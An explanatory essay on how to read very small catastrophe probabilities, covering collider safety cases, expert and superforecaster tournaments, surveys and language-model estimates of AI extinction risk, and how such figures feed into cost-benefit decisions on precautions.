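Scientists sometimes calculate probabilities far smaller than any record could test. Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants to know the probability of a catastrophe, and has to allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

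P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more precise calculation would hardly change it.

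An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low because it left out radioactivity, which was not yet understood. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

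The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. If an expert gives a 10% chance of extinction through AI, a small chance that the argument is flawed barely changes the estimate, and a large one may well lower it. With a 30% chance of a flaw, and a 1% risk of extinction if the argument is flawed, the estimate falls from 10% to 7.3%, so the formula doesn't raise every estimate of catastrophe.

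### The collider safety case

Physicists faced this problem around 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists who examined the danger had theoretical reasons to think that such strangelets could not exist or that the collider could not make them, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and stars don't explode as often as they would if strangelets were destroying them. One group calculated from the rate of stellar explosions that the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 1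 in 50 million. The other group derived several limits from the Moon's survival, the weakest of which was 1 in 10,000.

Both groups found these limits reassuring, but the physicist Kent (2003) showed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they were not, at least on their own. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people is an expected loss of 120 lives, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The group that studied the stars had also said that its result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At its calculated limit, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63%. The group that studied the Moon had written that even its weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew this claim after Kent's criticism, and its revised paper lowered the weakest limit to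 1 in 100,000, which still allows an expected loss of 60,000 lives.

Kent distinguished a limit from an estimate. The Moon's survival is consistent with a risk of zero, and current theory implies that the risk is zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the limit allows. In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the second group might have gone wrong. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be only about one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival, like a clean record of forecasts, therefore rules out high probabilities but is only weak evidence against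 low ones.

Kent did not assess the theoretical arguments, which the second group considered strong enough without the evidence from the Moon. The formula of Ord and colleagues applies to these arguments. One of the published arguments from nature needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the risk the argument was supposed to put an upper limit on. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an actual gap in the reasoning. If collisions like these did destroy planets, nobody would be alive on the destroyed ones to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

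The next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, raised fears about black holes, and its defenders built a better argument, in which each step covers the case where the previous one fails. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

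Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the LHC. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if there was one, would then have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without an argument. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but that is too short a time to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

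### Where the last two inputs come from

The formula is a theorem of probability, so any dispute has to be about its inputs. The table keeps the report's figure of one in a billion and varies the other two.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 10% | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
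| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

There is some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. These rates make 0.1% look modest, but the comparison is loose, because a retracted biology paper is not much like a safety report that several teams of physicists have checked. Many errors, like the gap in the RHIC argument, also don't overturn the conclusion.

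There is no such evidence for the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. It is roughly the probability that a well-informed person would have given before reading the argument. For a collider, some physicists might say one in a million or much less, because most ways of being wrong about strangelets don't end with the destruction of the Earth. Someone more concerned about how little we know about new physics might say 1%. Neither has a track record to support their estimate. The formula therefore relies on an expert probability of the least testable kind, even though the calculation it starts with seemed not to need expert judgement.

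The formula is therefore better suited to rejecting a final figure than to producing one. A reader who accepts one in a billion is assuming that the two unknown numbers multiply to less than about one in a billion, and the report rarely contains a defence of that assumption. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and the report's figure should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

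The chance that an argument is flawed is easier to reduce than the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. A second, independent argument helps a great deal, because two such arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing would both fail only one time in a million. Arguments that share a theory give less protection, and all three LHC arguments depend partly on the same understanding of gravity. Ord and colleagues also recommend asking another team to repeat the calculation, having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real, and checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

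Even a model that passes this last check may fail when someone extends it too far. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular mathematical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction through terrorism in the next 50 years. The data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation goes ten million times further. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the answer would be at least 1,000 times lower, and a new weapon could make it much higher. The chance that this argument is flawed is closer to certainty than to 0.1%, so the 3 in a billion estimate is almost useless.

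People can also overcorrect. In another of titotal's examples, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed has treated his own ignorance as evidence of danger. Even if he thought there was a 5% chance that the geologists were badly wrong, he would still have to multiply that 5% by the chance of an eruption in that case, and most of the ways they could be wrong don't involve Yellowstone erupting within 50 years.

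## What panels on extinction and AI catastrophe have shown

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but researchers can bring specialists and skilled forecasters together in a tournament to see whether they come to agree and which group does better on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers.

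### The 2022 tournament

Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team could read another team's reasoning before everyone gave a last forecast. Participants could earn bonuses for writing reasons that persuaded others and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, a form of reciprocal scoring.

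*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports forecasts of human extinction and of catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

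The institute reported that, in percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As ratios, the two gaps were similar. The AI experts' figure for extinction through AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction through nuclear war, the experts' median of 0.55% was more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so much of the disagreement may be about how easily anything, including AI, could wipe out humanity.

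Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. If the groups had disagreed only because one lacked evidence the other had, months of exchange should have narrowed the gap. But several participants who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* said the format made persuasion difficult. They argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence that the disagreement can't be resolved than it would be if it had followed a few long conversations.

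### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

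On AI, everybody expected too little. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
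| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so it is safer to treat them as little more than one piece of evidence. That would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the results were independent.

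Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology, although they were more accurate about AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore be due partly to insight and partly to specialists' tendency to expect a lot from their own subject.

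Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

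The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on extinction deserved more trust, but it found correlations close to zero between accuracy and those views. With 169 people, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1, though it would probably have detected a strong one. Scores based on only 38 questions are also noisy, which makes weak relationships even harder to detect. People could score well on many of the questions by predicting that little would change, and it is unclear how much that skill helps in judging a danger that would be a complete break with the past.

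Neither the superforecasters' record on elections and wars nor the specialists' knowledge of their subjects made one group more accurate than the other, so neither is a reason to prefer that group's extinction figure. To forecast what AI will be able to do in two years, it makes sense to start from the trend and lean towards the AI experts. For extinction through AI, someone with no other grounds for choosing should consider both 0.38% and 3%. Their unweighted average is about 1.7%, but the eightfold gap between them is more informative.

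More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

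### Surveys of AI researchers

The figure that journalists quote most often comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, when models could do far less than they can now. One version of its question, which set no deadline, concerned the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and individual answers from 0% to 100%. With the most extreme tenth removed, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

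AI Impacts defends the 5% in its *FAQ* about the survey by pointing out that four versions of the question got similar answers, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. This shows that the result did not depend on one odd phrase. But the version with the 10% median asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, which is a special case of the general question, so its median should not have been higher. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but random groups of that size should not differ in this direction if their members have exact probabilities in mind. More likely, many chose between 5% and 10% as round numbers that mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

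Later surveys have often asked about attitudes instead of probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in an autumn 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI systems. This result can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because a researcher who puts the chance at 1% may want a pause because the loss would be so great, while one who puts it at 20% may oppose a pause because they expect a less careful country to go ahead.

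The same difficulty affects the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Most of the national security experts in its survey, among them former senior officials and retired military commanders, thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. Their answers depend on both how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. If the majority grew next year, the respondents might have become more worried about AI or less willing to take risks for leadership.

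### A panel that answers again and again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated rounds. The May and June 2026 round produced the forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI catastrophe, and a median of 5% by 2100. An event counted as a catastrophe only if AI was the direct cause and over a tenth of humanity died within five years.

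Forecasters can disagree about whether AI is a "direct" cause of a catastrophe. If two states fought a war over control of AI and killed a billion people with ordinary nuclear missiles, one forecaster might count it as an AI catastrophe and another might not. In the written reasons that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated other dangers as separate. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, and roughly 30% assuming slow progress.

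Forecasts for the two futures differ most, proportionally, in the near term. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance with slow progress and a 1% chance with rapid progress, a factor of more than 12. By 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%, a factor of five. The overall median of 2% for 2050 matches the conditional medians of 1% and 5% if rapid progress gets a weight of one quarter and slow progress the rest. Medians need not combine this way, so the match is only a rough sign that the answers are consistent.

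The superforecasters on this panel took harm from AI seriously. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The disagreement grows as the event gets larger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others did not. Governments' responses to the first serious accidents could help show which side is right.

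Readers can still misread the results of a careful panel. For one question about how fast AI would advance, the institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, but its report first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. After critics objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The two readings differ because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid.

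### Adding up 24 risks

In a Delphi study from late 2025, 272 experts gave much higher figures than this panel. Noetel reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes extra precautions, and the other six more than 5%. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power.

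Anyone who reads such a list will want to know the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens. It can't be lower than 21.5%, because the chance that any of several things happens is at least as high as the chance of the likeliest. If the risks were independent, it would be at least

1 − 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%,

taking exactly 10% for each of the 18 and 5% for each of the others. Using the published figures for the five most severe risks raises it to about 93%. The experts' answers are therefore compatible with anything from about one chance in five to near certainty that an AI catastrophe happens by late 2030.

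Adding the 24 probabilities gives the average number of risks that turn catastrophic, which is at least 2.5 however strongly the risks are correlated. If the chance of any catastrophe is only 21.5%, the low end of the range, then in the futures where at least one risk turns catastrophic, nearly 12 of the 24 must do so on average (2.5 / 0.215 ≈ 11.6).

Some of the categories overlap, so one event can count under several. Noetel points out that if a terrorist group used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. It might also belong under competitive dynamics if a company had released the system early to stay ahead of a rival. But it is hard to see why the same attack would also make inequality, environmental harm and false information catastrophic. Taken at face value, the answers imply a chance of at least one catastrophe well above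 21.5%.

The threshold of harm makes this less alarming than it sounds. A risk counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or some civilisation-scale harm that can't be priced, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that Americans would report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even with slow AI progress. At that pace, losses would exceed $150 billion over five years. AI plays a part in only some of those crimes, but an expert who adds up many small frauds could reach the threshold without imagining a single disaster. An expert who pictures one large event would give a much lower probability for the same future.

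The scale has other weak points. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so an expert expecting a loss of $40 billion has no obvious category to choose. The scale also has no entry for harm to AI systems themselves, which is one of the 24 risks. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so the 24 figures do not represent the opinion of one fixed group.

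Noetel says the figures summarize what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. Small changes in the definitions could move a risk across that level. Noetel also warns against inferring a high probability that at least one catastrophe will occur, because the panel did not assess that and the outcomes are probably correlated. This rules out the 89% figure, but the panel's figures still imply a probability of at least 21.5%, which many readers would already call high for a five-year period.

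Elsewhere the study relies more on the numbers. Noetel observes that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and would probably make precautions mandatory. Those limits apply to the actual risk, so the comparison works only if the experts' beliefs are roughly accurate. The study is more reliable as a ranking, particularly where the gap between two risks is large, but the ranking also depends on how the question is asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns, but only twentieth when specialists rated how severe the harm would be.

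### What language models answer

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of cases.

Such close agreement among 241 language models is weaker evidence than it would be among 241 people who had studied the matter separately. The models learn from largely overlapping collections of text, which include the published surveys and thousands of articles about them, and developers then adjust the models by similar methods. Kauk found that 18% of the written explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A model that had learned both the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2%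 from the 2023 survey could give an answer near 10% without assessing the risk itself. If the errors of any two models correlated at 0.9, all 241 estimates together would provide hardly more information than one.

Models released from March 2026 onwards agreed more closely than older ones, though their estimates were no higher on average. They might agree because they reason better, or because they share more of their training material. Both explanations predict the same narrow spread, so the agreement isn't evidence for one over the other. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and checking whether it still estimates 10%. This would test the explanations much better than asking another 241 models.

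One pattern seems harder to explain as models repeating what people have written. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More capable models may assess the danger better, but they may also have memorized more of what worried people have written, and price is only a rough guide to capability. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed its best estimate, although it raised the upper end of its range.

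The Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard, launched in September 2026, uses a stricter definition and fewer models. It takes the median of four leading models' forecasts of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with AI as the immediate cause. At launch, the median was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than double those of the institute's human experts.

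The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, which means three forecasts were close together and one was far below them. The other two systems, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, come from the same two companies, so the panel is even less varied than a group of four systems might seem.

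The Forecasting Research Institute bases its case for the dashboard partly on a July 2026 result in which an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. This is good evidence that such systems can forecast near-term events. But in the 2022 tournament, skill on short-run questions had no visible connection with views on long-run risk, and there is no reason yet to think the connection is closer for AI systems. The dashboard may be most useful for showing how the estimates change. If all four systems double their estimates after an accident, the reasons they give could point people to something worth examining, even if the original estimates were wrong.

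### Why the answers differ so much

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction through AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction through AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment through AI | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
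| Delphi experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean, for the highest of 24 risks) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Four language models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% (median) |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | As in the 2023 survey | None | 10% (median) |

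Differing definitions explain much of the difference between rows. The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times the expert panel's 0.3% for 2030, but its threshold of harm is far lower. The study also uses means instead of medians, which probably raises its figures. But definitions can't explain why people who read the same question in 2023 gave answers from 0% to 100%, or why a tournament with fixed definitions ended with an eightfold gap.

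Selection explains part of that. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* added that joining a months-long contest on existential risk is a more unusual choice for an academic than for a habitual forecaster, so the academics who stayed may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas. The most concerned communities give far higher figures. At a February 2026 meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate from 59 people was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

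The gap between experts and superforecasters seems to depend a great deal on which experts the organisers invite. In 2022 the tournament's experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. In 2026 the experts on the institute's standing panel gave 10% to nearly the same outcome, close to the superforecasters' 9% in 2022. AI had advanced faster since 2022 than either group expected, which should have raised the later figure. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of experts worked in different fields and answered under different conditions.

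People who have read the same arguments still differ in their world views. The tournament's most and least worried participants gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future. They disagreed mostly about what to base their reasoning on. People who take the outside view start from a reference class, and point out that no technology has ever come close to wiping out humanity and that past predictions of doom have failed. Those who take the inside view start from how the technology works, and argue that past cases aren't comparable because nobody has built something more capable than people before.

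This makes the disagreement hard to settle with evidence. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a consistent person would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. When both sides expect nearly the same things over the next few years, few events in those years can provide that evidence, so people roughly keep their priors. Two specialists may differ tenfold in 2035 for the same reasons as in 2022, without either having made a mistake that the other could point to.

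### Reasons to think the estimates are too high

A survey's wording may suggest danger to people who had not been thinking about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research. He was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

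Only about one in seven of the researchers invited to the survey took part. If less worried researchers were more likely to decline, those who answered were more worried than the field as a whole. Half of them gave a probability of 5% or more. If everyone who didn't take part would have given less than 5%, only about 7% of those invited hold the view that headlines attribute to the typical researcher. That assumption is extreme, since most people ignore surveys because they are busy, but it shows how little the survey alone can establish about the whole field.

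Open questions produce different results. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The centre concluded that existential danger is not the main worry for most of them. This is good evidence of what researchers worry about but weaker evidence of how probable catastrophe is, because a person who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

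The answer format may push estimates up too. The public gave far higher figures for extinction when asked for percentages than when asked for odds, and the institute has not reported whether experts do the same. Some specialists also have careers that depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Even honest specialists may lean towards high estimates, because people who find a danger unconvincing rarely choose to work on it.

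### Reasons to think the estimates are too low

Every group in the tournament underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who gave the lowest figures for extinction, underestimated it most. The expert panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Someone who gave 0.5% because they were sure progress would be slow, and who now expects it to be rapid, might therefore move to about 2.5%. But even a fivefold increase would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% only to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

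Superforecasters also earned their reputations on questions where usually nothing dramatic happens. Predicting little change scores well on such questions, as the success of the no-change rule in the tournament shows, but it may fail badly when a new technology changes the conditions. A commenter on the tournament's results noted that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, both with excellent recent records, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities.

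Researchers may have professional reasons to avoid giving high estimates of the risk. AI has been through several "winters", when grand promises failed and funding collapsed, and a scientist who talks about machines taking over risks looking like the people who made those promises. Many researchers work for companies that would lose money if governments took the danger seriously. Forecasters in a tournament also risk little by giving too low a probability of extinction, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts if it happened.

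Narrow definitions can also lead readers to underestimate the total risk from AI if they treat an estimate of one outcome as the whole, even when the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. An estimate of extinction excludes a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines or of a small group that owns the machines. The panel's measure excludes a disaster that kills 500 million people.

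Framing and low response rates affect the 2023 survey most, and the failure to foresee AI progress most affects the superforecasters' figures from 2022. The standing panel answered in 2026, with a fixed definition and separate figures for slow and rapid progress, so its medians are the better starting point for the outcome it measures. They are still the opinions of people with no record of forecasting events of that size. For someone who expects rapid progress, the panel's 5% for 2050 is a better starting point than its overall 2%.

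## Using the number in a decision

In the tournament, the median probability of extinction through AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A government may not need to decide which estimate is better, because it might make the same choice under either. It should therefore work out the probability at which its decision would change, ideally before it asks anyone for an estimate.

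### The probability at which a precaution pays

Suppose that a precaution costs K and removes a share r of a risk, and that the catastrophe would cause a loss of L. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the precaution prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It pays if this is more than K, which means that

p > K / (rL).

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and that each of three precautions would remove a tenth of the risk.

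| Cost of the precaution | Pays if the probability is above | Worth buying at 0.38%? | Worth buying at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | 1% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 10% | No | No |

The typical superforecaster and the typical AI expert should both be willing to spend $10 billion but not $1 trillion. Their estimates differ eightfold, but this changes the decision only for the $100 billion precaution. Less typical members of each group would disagree about the other precautions too. As *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, a quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave a probability of at least 12%, which would justify even the trillion-dollar precaution. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so close to zero that they might refuse to spend $10 billion.

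The government still doesn't need an exact probability to decide on the $100 billion precaution. If it thinks that either 0.38% or 3% is right, the precaution is worth its cost as long as 3% has more than about a 24% chance of being right. Officials may find it easier to discuss whether the AI experts deserve that much weight than to choose a probability of extinction themselves.

The government can use the same figures to calculate how much it is worth spending to settle the disagreement. If it gives the two estimates equal weight, the precaution prevents an expected loss of $169 billion, for a gain of $69 billion after its cost. If research could first reveal which estimate was right, the government would gain $200 billion in one case and forgo the precaution in the other, for an average gain of $100 billion. The research would therefore be worth up to $31 billion, if waiting for it did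 not add to the danger. It would be worth nothing for the other two precautions, because the government would make the same choice whichever estimate was right.

Splitting up a programme can also reduce the disagreement. Suppose the first $10 billion of a $100 billion programme removes 4% of the risk and the remaining $90 billion removes 6%. The first part is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.25%, and the rest only if it is above 1.5%. Someone who puts the probability at 0.38% would reject the whole package but accept the first part.

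### What the calculation assumes

The size of the loss can matter more than the probability. A figure of $100 trillion includes a year of lost output but not the value of the lives lost. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives a loss of $8,000 trillion, which lowers every threshold in the table by a factor of 80. The trillion-dollar precaution is then worth its cost if the probability is above 0.125%, as both medians are. Two people who agree about the probability may disagree about the policy because they value the loss differently.

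Some people go further and count everyone who might ever be born, which can make the loss seem unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero, so every precaution that might help is justified, no matter how much money or effort it takes. The calculation also can't be used to compare two precautions, since each prevents an infinite expected loss.

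The share of the risk that a precaution removes is often as uncertain as the risk itself, although it gets much less attention. If the $10 billion precaution removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the lowest probability of catastrophe that justifies it rises from 0.1% to 1%. A precaution can also increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably do so. If they are right, no probability of extinction would justify the restrictions.

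The probability in the formula has to describe what would happen without the precaution. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is easier for asteroids than for AI. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the chance of a fatal impact near zero, but people would still need to prepare. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the natural risk separately. AI has no natural risk, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they are told. The probabilities can be useful even without a clear baseline, though the commenter concluded otherwise, because a government can ask experts what would happen with and without one particular law. If they say 2.7% and 3%, the law removes a tenth of the risk. But few people can reliably tell 2.7% from 3%, so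 it is better to ask directly what share of the risk the law would remove.

The formula also treats risk as probability times loss, which is only one conception of risk, and it assumes that a decision-maker should maximise expected value. Stefánsson identifies two consequences that people may dislike when the outcome is a catastrophe. One is that a small enough chance of human extinction is worth accepting for a 0.1% rise in world output. People take similar risks with their own lives, for instance when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, though the trade sounds monstrous when the risk is extinction. The other is that reducing a risk from 1% to zero is worth no more than reducing it from 51% to 50%. A government that would pay extra to eliminate a danger has to add that preference to the calculation.

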